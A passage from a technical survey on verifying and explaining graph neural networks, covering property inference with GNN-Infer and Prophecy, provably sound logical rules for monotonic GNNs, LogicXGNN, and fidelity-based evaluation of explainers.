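Every ReLU or maximum can double the number of cases. Marabou rules many of them out early by calculating the range of values each neuron can take, but large networks still take a lot of computation to verify. An earlier verifier, Reluplex, could not determine within 12 hours whether one property held for the ACAS Xu network, which has only 300 hidden neurons.

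When the tool Prophecy reports a rule as proved, the proof may cover only one input. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe the current version in *Prophecy* (2025). It first tries to prove a rule for the whole range of values seen in the inputs that support it. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the rule by fixing the values in the chosen layer to those of a single input. If that fails too, it fixes the input itself. This last attempt cannot fail, because it only confirms what the network does on an input that somebody has already run. Users should therefore check how many inputs the proved version of a rule covers.

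The tool paper gives two examples from a network that classifies handwritten digits. In 15 seconds and without any narrowing, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 that 4,332 training images support. For a rule about the digit 2, the first attempt ruled out confusion with six of the other nine digits but timed out on the remaining three, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

### From one structure to every graph that contains it

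At this point GNN-Infer has proved properties of two-node graphs, which are too small to matter for debugging. To make the properties useful, it changes the condition "the graph *is* this structure" to "the graph *contains* this structure". The proof doesn't cover the new condition, because the rest of the graph may have any size and the GNN no longer converts to a feed-forward network. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* gives a reason not to expect a quick general way to prove the wider statement. It shows that verifying GNNs that compute with limited-precision numbers is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory.

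The wider statement may also be false. The third property becomes the statement that a node stays unvisited if it and one incoming neighbour are both unvisited. Nodes 0 and 2 of the earlier example graph are a counterexample. The maximum over these two nodes is $\max(s_0, s_2) = 0$, but the GNN also includes the visited node 1, gets 1, and outputs "visited" for node 0.

GNN-Infer repairs such properties by adding information about the structure's surroundings. For each node in the structure, it applies the GNN's first layer once to the structure alone and once to the full graph, then subtracts one result from the other. For node 0 in this pair, the results are 0 and 1, and the difference of 1 comes from something outside the pair. GNN-Infer then trains a decision tree on these differences to predict where the property holds, and adds the tree's prediction as a further condition of the property.

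Nguyen and colleagues work through the repair for the single-node structure, where the faulty property is "an unvisited node stays unvisited". Four nodes of the example graph are unvisited:

| Node | Own state | Maximum over the node and its neighbours | Difference | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

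The tree needs only one question, whether the maximum is 0. The mended property is

$$s_i = 0 \ \wedge\ \max_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} s_j = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ s_i' = 0$$

This is the third requirement of breadth-first search. The same condition corrects the two-node property and makes its second node redundant, because a condition on all neighbours already covers that node.

When a GNN predicts a number instead of a class, GNN-Infer fits a linear regression to the error and adds the result to the property's conclusion. One of the tests used the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour is shorter than the best route so far. For a node $y$ whose distance $d_y$ is already the smallest within the structure, GNN-Infer found

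$$d_y' = d_y - 0.99\,f + 0.00000429$$

where $f$ is how much shorter the best route in the full graph is. The exact rule is $d_y' = d_y - f$. Nguyen and colleagues built this GNN by hand to follow the exact rule, so the 0.99 comes from the regression. With a trained GNN, an expert who saw the same formula could not tell whether the small error was in the model or in the property.

The repair uses only a GNN's first layer, a choice Nguyen and colleagues made to keep the conditions readable, so in GNNs with several layers it misses the influence of nodes beyond direct neighbours. In the breadth-first search tests, the properties inferred for every one-layer GNN held without exception. Four GNNs had properties with exceptions, and all four had two or three layers. This is consistent with the missing nodes causing the exceptions but does not confirm it, since the properties of eight other GNNs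 with two or three layers had no exceptions.

### How many known properties it recovers

Nguyen and colleagues tested GNN-Infer on hand-built GNNs for three algorithms whose correct properties they could write down in advance. The algorithms were breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. Two of the authors independently judged whether inferred properties were equivalent to known ones, then discussed their disagreements.

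| Algorithm | Known properties | Recovered | Approximate properties in place of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 3 | 3 | none needed |
| Depth-first search | 6 | 2 | 89 |
| Bellman-Ford | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 94 |

The properties that GNN-Infer missed in depth-first search involve statements about all of a node's neighbours, such as "none of them is unvisited", or comparisons between them, such as "this one has the highest priority". GNN-Infer replaced these with fixed thresholds, such as the node's priority being above a certain number. In the sampled graphs, a node with such a high priority usually does come first, but a new graph may contain two such nodes. An expert would also have to read 89 approximations, about 22 for each missing property, and work out the four short rules behind them.

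To score the approximations, Nguyen and colleagues measured each property's *confidence*, the share of inputs meeting its condition that also satisfy its conclusion. They considered a property likely correct if its confidence was above 0.9. They report that no property of the hand-built GNNs fell below 0.9, but their appendix gives 0.880 for one of the two depth-first search tasks.

They then inferred properties for 33 GNNs trained on the same algorithms and found an average confidence of about 0.95. The lowest value was 0.791, for a depth-first search model that was fully accurate. On GNNs trained on Cora and a second citation dataset, PubMed, confidence ranged from 0.80 to 0.998. The repair step raised confidence substantially for one of the Cora models, from about 0.37 if the reported improvement is a relative gain.

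Confidence has two limits as a measure of quality. It does not account for coverage, so a property that applies to only a few nodes can have a confidence of 1. It also measures agreement with the GNN, whether or not the GNN is right. Even the least accurate breadth-first search model yielded properties with perfect confidence.

The analysis took about four hours for 1,000 graphs on a six-core desktop computer. Running GNNExplainer took two of those hours, at seven to eight seconds per graph. Finding the structures in the dataset took up to 20 minutes, inferring and proving properties took up to 90 minutes, and converting to a feed-forward network took less than a second. Nguyen and colleagues consider this reasonable for work that can run in the background, but it would be slow for a practitioner who wants to change the GNN and repeat the analysis.

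### Two faulty models

Nguyen and colleagues also give a small demonstration of debugging, with two of the trained breadth-first search models. The first, bfs1, has an accuracy of 0.73. GNN-Infer found the following property of it, for any graph with a link from node 1 to node 0:

$$s_1 = 0 \ \wedge\ s_0 = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ s_0' = 0$$

Under this property, a visited node with an unvisited incoming neighbour becomes unvisited. The property has perfect confidence, meaning bfs1 behaved this way on every matching input. This behaviour contradicts the requirement that a visited node stay visited.

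This is the best evidence in the paper that properties can help with debugging. The accuracy had already shown that bfs1 was faulty, and a direct test of the requirement would have found the failures. But the practitioner would have had to notice that all the failing nodes had an unvisited neighbour, and the property supplies that common factor.

The inferred properties do not identify the cause of the fault in bfs1. A forgotten self-link would produce much the same symptom, and badly trained weights might too. The paper's table of models offers a better clue. It lists bfs2, another GNN of the same type and size, with full accuracy, although the accompanying text names bfs2 as one of the weak models. If the table is right, the design can do the task and the fault probably arose in training. Nguyen and colleagues do not report repairing bfs1, so the demonstration stops at a partial diagnosis.

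The second model, bfs5, has an accuracy of 0.90. For this model, GNN-Infer found two properties that agree with the specification but have low confidence: an unvisited node with only unvisited neighbours stays unvisited, and a visited node with an unvisited neighbour stays visited. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that bfs5 probably fails when a node and its neighbours are all unvisited, or when a node should change from unvisited to visited. The first part of this diagnosis fits the evidence, but the second does not follow, because neither property is about a node that should change.

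The case for GNN-Infer is weaker with bfs5. Both properties repeat parts of the specification, and anyone who has the specification can run the GNN on the dataset and count how often it breaks each requirement. Low confidence is also an unreliable warning sign by itself. Confidence is 0.888 for bfs5 and 0.89 for bfs8, but bfs8 has an accuracy of 1, so its properties must have been imprecise. To tell a faulty model from an imprecise property, a practitioner has to know whether the GNN ought to satisfy the low-scoring property.

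### Judging properties without a specification

Both diagnoses depended on knowing what breadth-first search should do. Some practical GNNs also have a requirement that people can write down. Decima, a GNN that schedules jobs on shared computers, should be strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some. The check needed no inferred properties because people had already stated the requirement.

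For most GNNs nobody has such a statement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest inferring properties from many different models and collecting the ones that every future model should have. But models trained on the same flawed data can share a fault. If colour identifies the digit in everyone's training images, the models will share the property "this colour means 7".

The alternative is to show the properties to someone who knows the subject. This worked for ACAS Xu, where Gopinath, Converse and colleagues took inferred properties to domain experts. One of them was that, at a certain distance and certain angles, the speeds of the two aircraft make no difference and the advice is always "clear of conflict". The experts confirmed that it was valid and new to them. But the inputs in that case were a few physical quantities with familiar names. In an illustration by Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues,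 a structure of just three nodes with two features each already leads to a condition made up of six inequalities, one of which is

$$x_{0,0} + x_{1,0} - 2x_{0,1} - 2x_{1,1} \le 0$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is feature $j$ of node $i$. An expert on fake accounts can tell whether a suspicious page should matter, but may have no opinion on whether one weighted sum of features should exceed another. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask any experts outside their team to read GNN-Infer's properties.

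### An attribution at the first step

GNN-Infer cannot fully replace attribution, because it uses GNNExplainer to choose the structures. A misleading attribution can make GNN-Infer waste time on an irrelevant structure or overlook a relevant one. It cannot make a false property look true, because GNN-Infer tests every property against the GNN itself.

GNN-Infer's fixed cut-off can make it miss a structure. In Singh and Mukherjea's example from Cora, GNNExplainer scored all four links of a misclassified paper between 0.73 and 0.74. GNN-Infer's threshold of 0.8 would have discarded them all, leaving no information about the neighbours that may have caused the error.

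gSpan keeps the shapes that recur most often among the attributions, which suits a search for the GNN's usual behaviour. It may miss a fault that affects only a few nodes, because the shape involved may be too rare. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless had some success using inferred properties against planted backdoors, which typically rest on few examples. A property would be easier to infer from the link-counting model. GNNExplainer should mark three links wherever that model outputs "visited", since fewer would not be enough, so the three-link shape would be common. The property also remains true when the graph contains additional links, because they never bring the count below three.

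## The case for logical rules that provably hold

GNN-Infer proves properties for one small structure at a time, but when it generalizes them to whole graphs, they are only likely to hold. Other research obtains rules that hold on every possible input by restricting the GNN's weights during training, so that its output on one small graph determines its output on infinitely many larger ones.

Most of this research concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts as labels on nodes and typed links between them. For example, a node for a person may carry the label "woman", and a "has child" link may lead from it to another node. Knowledge graphs usually lack many true facts, so engineers train GNNs to predict them.

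### Rules in Datalog

Datalog is a simple logical language for deriving new facts from known ones. A Datalog rule has a body, which lists conditions, and a head, which states the conclusion. For example:

$$\mathrm{woman}(x) \wedge \mathrm{hasChild}(x,y) \rightarrow \mathrm{mother}(x)$$

The variables $x$ and $y$ can stand for any nodes. The rule derives mother(Ann) from the facts woman(Ann) and hasChild(Ann, Bob). If the rule is sound for a GNN, the GNN also predicts "mother" for Ann in every graph that contains these two facts.

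Rules like this one are monotonic, meaning that adding facts never overturns a conclusion. Ann is still a mother after someone records her profession or a second child. The rule "a person with no recorded child is childless" is not monotonic, because a new fact can overturn its conclusion. A GNN with unrestricted weights can also be non-monotonic, so a rule it follows on a small graph may fail on a larger one.

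### Why non-negative weights make a model monotonic

Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, work with GNNs that add up their messages. Each layer computes

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(b + A\,x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{c} B_c \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_c(i)} x_j^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

where $x_i^{(\ell)}$ holds the features of node *i* after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}_c(i)$ is the set of nodes that send it messages along links of type *c*. $A$ and $B_c$ hold the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that never decreases and never outputs a negative number, such as a ReLU. In the input, a feature is 1 if the node has a certain label and 0 if it does not.

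Suppose that no weight in $A$ or $B_c$ is negative. Adding a label changes a 0 to a 1, and adding a link adds a non-negative term to a sum. Neither change can lower the total inside $\sigma$, so neither can lower the features after the first layer. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the final score cannot fall either. The GNN predicts a label when this score reaches a cut-off, so any label it predicted before the addition is still predicted afterwards. The constant $b$ may be negative because it is the same for every graph.

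The argument also works for the maximum. For instance, the reference model for breadth-first search is monotonic because a new link can make a node visited but never unvisited. The argument fails for the mean, even without negative weights, because a new neighbour with low features lowers the average.

### Testing a rule with a single run

Soundness is nevertheless simple to test for GNNs that aggregate with the mean, a common default. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, keep the weights non-negative and build the smallest dataset that satisfies the rule's body. For the rule about mothers, this is a node *a* with the label "woman" and a "has child" link to an unlabeled node *b*. They then run the GNN once on this dataset. The rule is sound if and only if the GNN predicts "mother" for *a*.

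A small invented model shows why one run is enough. It lets messages travel from child to parent and gives each person the score

$$0.4\,w_x + 0.3 \cdot \underset{y}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(1 + p_y)$$

where $w_x$ is 1 if $x$ has the label "woman", and $p_y$ is 1 if the child $y$ has the label "pupil". The mean counts as 0 for a person without children. The model predicts "mother" if the score is at least 0.65.

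| Person $x$ | Mean over children | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, one child without labels (the test dataset) | 1 | 0.70 | mother |
| Woman, one pupil | 2 | 1.00 | mother |
| Woman, one pupil and one child without labels | 1.5 | 0.85 | mother |
| Woman, no children | 0 | 0.40 | none |
| Not labelled "woman", one pupil | 2 | 0.60 | none |

The second child in the third row lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.85, so this model's scores are not monotonic. But no woman with children can score below 0.70. A blank node, one without labels or incoming messages, has the lowest possible features at every layer, because labels and messages can only raise them. An average over children is therefore lowest when all of them are blank, as in the test dataset. More labels on the woman herself, or links of other types, can only raise her score. So if the GNN predicts "mother" in the test dataset,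 it must do so for every woman with a child. Otherwise, the test dataset is a counterexample to the rule.

For the sum and the maximum, a rule may need several runs of the GNN. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) explain that two variables of a rule may refer to the same node, which gives the GNN a different and sometimes smaller graph. They therefore run the GNN once for each way the variables could coincide. A rule with two variables needs two runs, one with distinct nodes and one with a single node linked to itself.

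An expert can also use these tests to check whether a GNN meets a specification. If the specification requires visited nodes to stay visited, the smallest test graph is a single visited node. A GNN that is missing its self-link outputs "unvisited" for that node, so one run reveals the fault.

### What a mean-based GNN cannot guarantee

The one-run test accepts only rules with simple bodies. These can mention the labels of $x$ and require that $x$ has some neighbour along a given type of link, but they cannot put conditions on that neighbour. Morris and Horrocks prove that this restriction loses little for mean-based GNNs with non-negative weights. They consider a large class of monotonic rules, built from "and", "or" and "at least *n* neighbours such that". If a rule from this class is sound for such a GNN, a set of simple sound rules yields all of that rule's conclusions.

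This has a strange consequence for a rule about grandmothers:

$$\mathrm{woman}(x) \wedge \mathrm{hasChild}(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{hasChild}(y,z) \rightarrow \mathrm{grandmother}(x)$$

Suppose the rule is sound, and take a woman with one child who has children. Now give her more and more childless children. The average over her children approaches that of a woman whose children are all childless, yet the GNN must keep predicting "grandmother". Since the score changes smoothly and never drops below the cut-off, it must also reach the cut-off for a woman with a single childless child. The rule can therefore be sound only if the GNN calls every mother a grandmother. (This depends on the GNN accepting scores exactly equal to the cut-off. Other rules can be sound if scores have to exceed it.)

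A GNN could identify grandmothers correctly in all realistic data and still have no sound rule for them, because a sound rule must also hold for unrealistic families, such as those with thousands of children. The absence of a sound rule is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

Some mean-based GNNs also compute properties that no set of ordinary logical rules can fully express, such as whether at least half of a node's neighbours have a certain label. By contrast, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau show that a finite Datalog program can reproduce every prediction of a monotonic GNN that uses the maximum. In principle, a computer can find this program by testing every rule up to a certain size.

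### Rules without conditions

Morris and Horrocks trained mean-based GNNs with non-negative weights on seven datasets, five GNNs for each, and searched for sound rules. One dataset was LUBM, a benchmark about universities in which the GNN predicts whether a node is, for example, a course or a professor. The GNNs were 91.5% accurate on the test data. On average, each had 11.6 sound rules with conditions and 2 with an empty body. A rule with an empty body has no conditions, so it applies to every node, and one of these rules classifies every node as a publication.

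On FB237v1, a dataset of general facts from the Freebase knowledge base, an average of 29 rules had empty bodies. Accuracy was only 71.8%, so the test score was already some sign of a problem. The LUBM result is more impressive because the overall score looked good. Separate scores for each label would probably also have revealed the problem, but they require labelled test data, whereas the rule test requires only one run on a blank node.

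Morris and Horrocks trace the rule about publications to the fact that publications in LUBM have no incoming links. A publication with a missing label looks like a blank node to the GNN, so the GNN has to learn to output "publication" for blank nodes. An unrestricted GNN could add exceptions for nodes with evidence of being something else. With non-negative weights, no evidence can count against a conclusion, so the GNN labels everything a publication. The restriction that made the proof possible probably contributed to the fault. Consistent with this, the restriction reduced precision on the test set (the share of predicted facts that are true) from 96.9% to 87.8%, but hardly changed recall (the share of true facts that the GNN predicts).

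Other rules exposed less drastic errors. One GNN had learned that research assistants are graduate students, which is sensible, but also that all graduate students are research assistants. Some sound rules are useless for debugging. For example, one concludes that a node is a full professor if it advises someone and is both a department and an undergraduate, but nothing in a real university is both.

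On three of the seven datasets, the search found an average of only 0.4, 0 and 1 sound rules. One of these was WN-sym, which its makers had filled with the conclusions of monotonic rules. GNNs that use the sum and non-negative weights had learned all of those rules soundly, and Morris and Horrocks suggest that the sum or the maximum may be preferable when people need proofs. The search also takes much more computation as the number of labels and link types grows. On FB237v1 they tested only rules with at most one condition, which already meant 56,169 candidates.

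They also provide a sound rule for each individual prediction. The rule describes the node's surroundings in detail, including how many neighbours it has, and guarantees the same prediction for any node with matching surroundings. Like an attribution, it starts from one case, but it comes with a proof. On LUBM these rules had 25 conditions on average. Using simple rules wherever possible reduced the average to 11, which is still a lot to read.

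### Ordinary models with no sound rule

The 2024 study by Morris and colleagues asked whether unrestricted GNNs learn sound rules. They trained R-GCN, a popular GNN for knowledge graphs, on several datasets enriched with the conclusions of known rules. In the easiest dataset, most of the facts to predict followed from rules of the form "if $R(x,y)$ then $S(x,y)$". R-GCN reached 99.66% accuracy on one version of this dataset, yet it had no sound Datalog rules, and neither did any other R-GCN that they trained in the ordinary way.

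The proof uses negative weights. Suppose that a GNN adds up its messages and that each child with the label "pupil" lowers a person's score for "mother" by 0.01. For any rule that concludes "mother" and any family that satisfies its body, adding enough pupils to the person's children will push the score below the cut-off. The body still holds, so the rule derives "mother", but the GNN no longer predicts it. In GNNs with several layers, the negative effect may travel along a chain of links. Morris and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 combinations of labels and link types for each GNN and found that every output of every ordinary R-GCN could be lowered this way.

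Morris and colleagues conclude that the result raises doubts about accuracy as a measure of what such models have learned. Those doubts are fair if a model has to work on arbitrary graphs. For debugging, the result is less alarming, because a counterexample may need more neighbours than any real node has. A rule that fails only on such graphs could still be a useful description of the model. Morris and colleagues propose looser definitions of soundness as future work.

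They then changed the training to obtain some sound rules. The strictest version sets every negative weight to zero after each training step. A milder version zeroes only as many of the smallest weights, by absolute value, as needed to make more than a chosen share of the outputs provably monotonic. The table shows the results on a dataset generated from both monotonic rules and rules with exceptions, such as "if $R(x,y)$ holds and $y$ has no link of type $S$, then $T(x,y)$".

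| Training | Accuracy | Monotonic rules behind the data that are sound for the GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% of outputs monotonic | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% of outputs monotonic | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Going from no sound rules to about half of the correct ones lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. But on data generated only from monotonic rules, the GNNs without negative weights were at most 0.12 points less accurate, and on some datasets they were more accurate.

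### The price of a proof

These results support the objection that researchers obtain proofs by giving up part of what the model can do. Morris and colleagues concede that GNNs without negative weights "could be too restrictive", since real data may well contain rules with exceptions. The objection is stronger for debugging. Someone with a faulty GNN wants to know what is wrong with that GNN, and retraining it with non-negative weights produces a different model, which may lack the original fault or have new ones.

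The reply is that restricted models often perform just as well. For mean-based GNNs, Morris and Horrocks report the following test accuracies:

| Dataset | Unrestricted weights | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% |
| WN-hier (monotonic rules) | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| WN-sym (monotonic rules) | 99.4% | 100% |
| WN-hier_nmhier (includes rules with exceptions) | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% |
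| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% |

The last three are standard benchmarks for predicting missing links, and the restricted GNNs did better on all of them. Morris and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in GNNs with an added scoring function, which decides from two nodes' features whether a link should join them. Monotonic versions lost about 5 points on data generated from rules and usually gained on the standard benchmarks. With one scoring function, RESCAL, accuracy on FB237v1 rose from 58.8% to 91%. Another, NAM, worked poorly under the restriction, and its accuracy on WN-hier fell from 92.1% to 67.9%.

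Some of these gains may have little to do with better learning. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose on a validation set. The 2024 paper warns that its validation sets offered few data points for choosing a sensible cut-off. In the 2025 paper, the unrestricted models nearly always scored higher on the validation sets by a measure that needs no cut-off. The paper suggests that these models overfitted. A poorly chosen cut-off could also explain part of the gap.

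The reply works for some knowledge graphs, and for engineers who can choose the design before training. It does not show that non-negative weights would suit a fake-account detector, where a long history of normal activity should count against an account being fake. An engineer could add a label for accounts without such a history, but would have to know in advance that this matters.

A model can also have many sound rules and still perform poorly. With NAM on NELLv1, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound. The model predicted almost everything, which gave it perfect recall but a precision of only 52%.

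### Rules for any model, without a proof

For an already trained GNN, the alternative is to fit rules to its behaviour. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present a tool for this in *LogicXGNN* and say it works with any GNN design. The tool mainly explains predictions about whole graphs and, like Prophecy, applies decision trees to the values inside the network.

LogicXGNN first trains a decision tree to predict the GNN's output from the features of the whole graph in the last layer. This tree identifies a few informative features and a threshold for each. The tool describes every node by the shape of its surroundings and by which of the informative features exceed their thresholds. Each combination that occurs becomes a building block for rules. A second tree learns which blocks must be present or absent for each class, and further trees translate the blocks into conditions on the input, such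 as the type of an atom. In an example by Geng and colleagues, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if and only if some node has exactly two links.

The LogicXGNN paper writes its rule with the symbol for "for all graphs", but does not prove that the rule holds for all graphs. It measures how often the rules and the GNN give the same answer on test graphs, weighted by class. Agreement ranged from 74% to 85% on five common datasets, including 81% on molecules that may cause mutations. On three larger datasets of social networks it was 60%, 65% and 87%. These scores are better than those of two earlier rule-based tools, and LogicXGNN was 10 to 100 times faster. But on the mutation data, the rules give a different answer from the GNN for roughly one molecule in five. Morris and Horrocks point out, about an earlier method of this kind, that rules from a decision tree are not provably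 sound if the tree is not equivalent to the GNN.

Geng and colleagues show that measured agreement can be misleading if it is not based on what users see. GraphTrail, an earlier tool, had a reported agreement of 66% on the mutation data, but this was calculated using abstract concepts inside the tool. Geng and colleagues found that none of the pieces of molecules it showed users were chemically valid, while all of those shown by LogicXGNN were.

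LogicXGNN also recovered the correct rule for an artificial dataset in which a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. This is encouraging for describing what a GNN has learned, but the tool has a drawback for debugging. It builds the class rules only from training graphs that the GNN classified correctly, so the data behind the rules excludes the mistakes that an engineer wants to understand.

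## What each kind of explanation guarantees

An expert who trusts a false explanation may search for a fault that the GNN does not have. How far an explanation can mislead depends partly on its scope, meaning the set of inputs it covers. The following statements are all true of the reference model for breadth-first search. They run from narrow to wide scope:

- One input: in the example graph, node 0 comes out "unvisited" without the link from node 1.
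- All completions of one explanation: as long as the link from node 1 remains, node 0 comes out "visited" whichever other links of the example graph someone deletes.
- All inputs of one structure: in any graph made up of two nodes and a link between them, the second node becomes visited if the first is visited.
- All inputs: in any graph, a node with a visited incoming neighbour becomes visited.

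People can also test a statement on a sample of inputs to estimate how often it holds, but the estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

### Fidelity

Researchers usually check an attribution on the input it explains. They keep or remove the explained part, run the GNN again and see how much the output changes. Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives to the class of interest for the graph $G$, and let $G_S$ be the explained part. Two common fidelity scores are

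$$\mathrm{fid}_{keep} = |p(G_S) - p(G)|, \qquad \mathrm{fid}_{remove} = p(G) - p(G \setminus G_S)$$

A good explanation has a low first score and a high second one. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of causing mutations, and an explainer marks its nitro group as important. If the GNN gives 0.7 for the nitro group alone and 0.3 for the rest of the molecule, the scores are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and both suggest that the group matters to the prediction.

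The two scores can also conflict. For example, node 0 may have two visited neighbours, nodes 1 and 2, and an attribution may mark only the link from node 1. Either link is enough for "visited", so both scores are 0. That is the best possible value for the first score, but for the second it suggests that the link is irrelevant. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable in general, since an explanation that does well on one may do badly on another.

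More seriously, both scores require running the GNN on a graph that may look nothing like its training data. A nitro group on its own has three atoms and no carbon. If the GNN gave it a probability of only 0.2, the reason could be that the GNN doesn't rely on nitro groups, or that it handles three-atom graphs badly.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found signs of this on MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. They compared the GNN's internal representations of whole molecules with those of the explanations. The representations of explanations for toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the GNN classified these explanations as non-toxic even though they were valid toxic fragments.

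They then scored several explainers and three artificial ones on six datasets. The first artificial explainer marked the links that the dataset's makers consider correct, the second marked the opposite, and the third chose at random. The correct links got a fidelity-based score of only about 0.5 out of 1 on every annotated dataset but one. The opposite of the correct links scored best by far on graphs made from handwritten digits, and the random choice scored best on one synthetic dataset. On five of the six datasets, the top three explainers also changed depending on whether the researchers deleted links outright or set their weights to zero.

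These results don't necessarily show that fidelity is unreliable, because the annotations record which links *should* matter. A GNN that has learned a shortcut may rely on other links, and then the annotated ones deserve a low score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, which people need to do when debugging.

### Correcting for unfamiliar graphs

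GInX-Eval, the procedure that Amara and colleagues propose, makes the altered graphs familiar to the GNN. It removes the highest-ranked links from all graphs, trains the GNN a little further on the reduced training graphs, and tests it on the reduced test graphs. If $t$ is the share of explanatory links removed, the score is

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

A sharp rise means that the removed links carried information the GNN could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put such links first:

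$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

Suppose removing the top 10% of links lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6, and accuracy stays there as more links are removed. EdgeRank is then 0.3. If accuracy instead drops to 0.6 only when the share of links removed rises from 80% to 90%, EdgeRank is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$.

By this test, many popular explainers did no better than choosing links at random. GNNExplainer and most of the explainers that use a trained network to generate explanations did better than the gradient-based ones, which included Integrated Gradients. McCloskey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, but their counterexamples do not depend on it.

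The extra training is a drawback for debugging because GInX-Eval no longer tests the GNN that needs explaining. For the fake-account detector with a backdoor, an explainer might correctly mark the links to the suspicious page. Once these links are removed from all graphs, further training may teach the GNN to use legitimate signs instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the explainer gets a low score even though it found the backdoor. Similarly, Amara and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until the last of several correlated links is removed. They also think the procedure takes too much computation for routine use.

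Other corrections leave the GNN unchanged and change the graph less. Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes a random share of the links instead of all of them, so the test graphs stay closer to the original.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to the mask itself. The masks of explainers such as GNNExplainer make each message smaller as well as less informative. If $\rho_e$ is the weight on link $e$ and $\eta_e$ is that link's share of the total squared size of all messages in a layer, then masking shrinks the total to at most

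$$1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. With all weights at 0.5, only a quarter is left. The gap between masked and original messages widened from layer to layer in their experiments, even when they masked the graph according to the annotated correct explanation. A better choice of links therefore does not cure it.

NICE replaces part of each message with noise of the same size. For a message $m$, it draws a vector $\epsilon$ of equal length in a random direction and sends

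$$\sqrt{\rho}\;m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

The expected squared length is $\rho|m|^2 + (1-\rho)|m|^2 = |m|^2$, so the message keeps its size on average for any $\rho$. The method then searches for the smallest amount of restored information that keeps the prediction high and steady under the noise, and scores each link by its contribution. On eight benchmarks, it improved average recall by 8.67% and AUC by 7.57% over the best competitor.

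Noise of the right size can still be unlike anything in the training data. In the breadth-first search model, a message is a single number, so the noise's random direction can only be plus or minus. The noise for a message of 1 is therefore sometimes −1, which no node ever sends. A message of 0 has no length and stays 0 under any amount of noise, so the method could not disturb the information that a neighbour is unvisited. These problems are milder in real GNNs, whose messages contain more numbers.

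### An upper limit on unfaithfulness

Fidelity scores are measurements. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They take a node $u$ and a set $K$ that contains $u$ and slightly altered versions of it, with small changes to its features or links. An explanation $E_u$ is faithful if the GNN gives nearly the same output with and without the parts that the explanation leaves out, on average over $K$. They prove that

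$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u' \in K} \big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2 \;\le\; \gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the GNN, $G_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that influences $u'$, and $t$ deletes whatever the explanation does not mark. $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the node's internal representation. The factor $\gamma$ is a product of Lipschitz constants, each of which limits how much one step of the GNN can magnify a difference.

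The limit may be too high to rule out any explanation. Two lists of class probabilities can differ by at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, on this measure. For a GNN with three steps that can each magnify a difference fivefold, $\gamma = 125$. If $K$ has ten nodes and $\Delta$ is only 0.1, the limit is 13.75, so every possible explanation satisfies it.

A low limit isn't informative about faults either. For an explanation that selects node features, $\Delta$ is the features left out, so the limit is 0 for an explanation that selects every feature. The formula also doesn't identify which parts the GNN used. In experiments on nine real datasets, random explanations, especially random links, were often as faithful as those of established explainers and sometimes more so.

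### Different runs, different explanations

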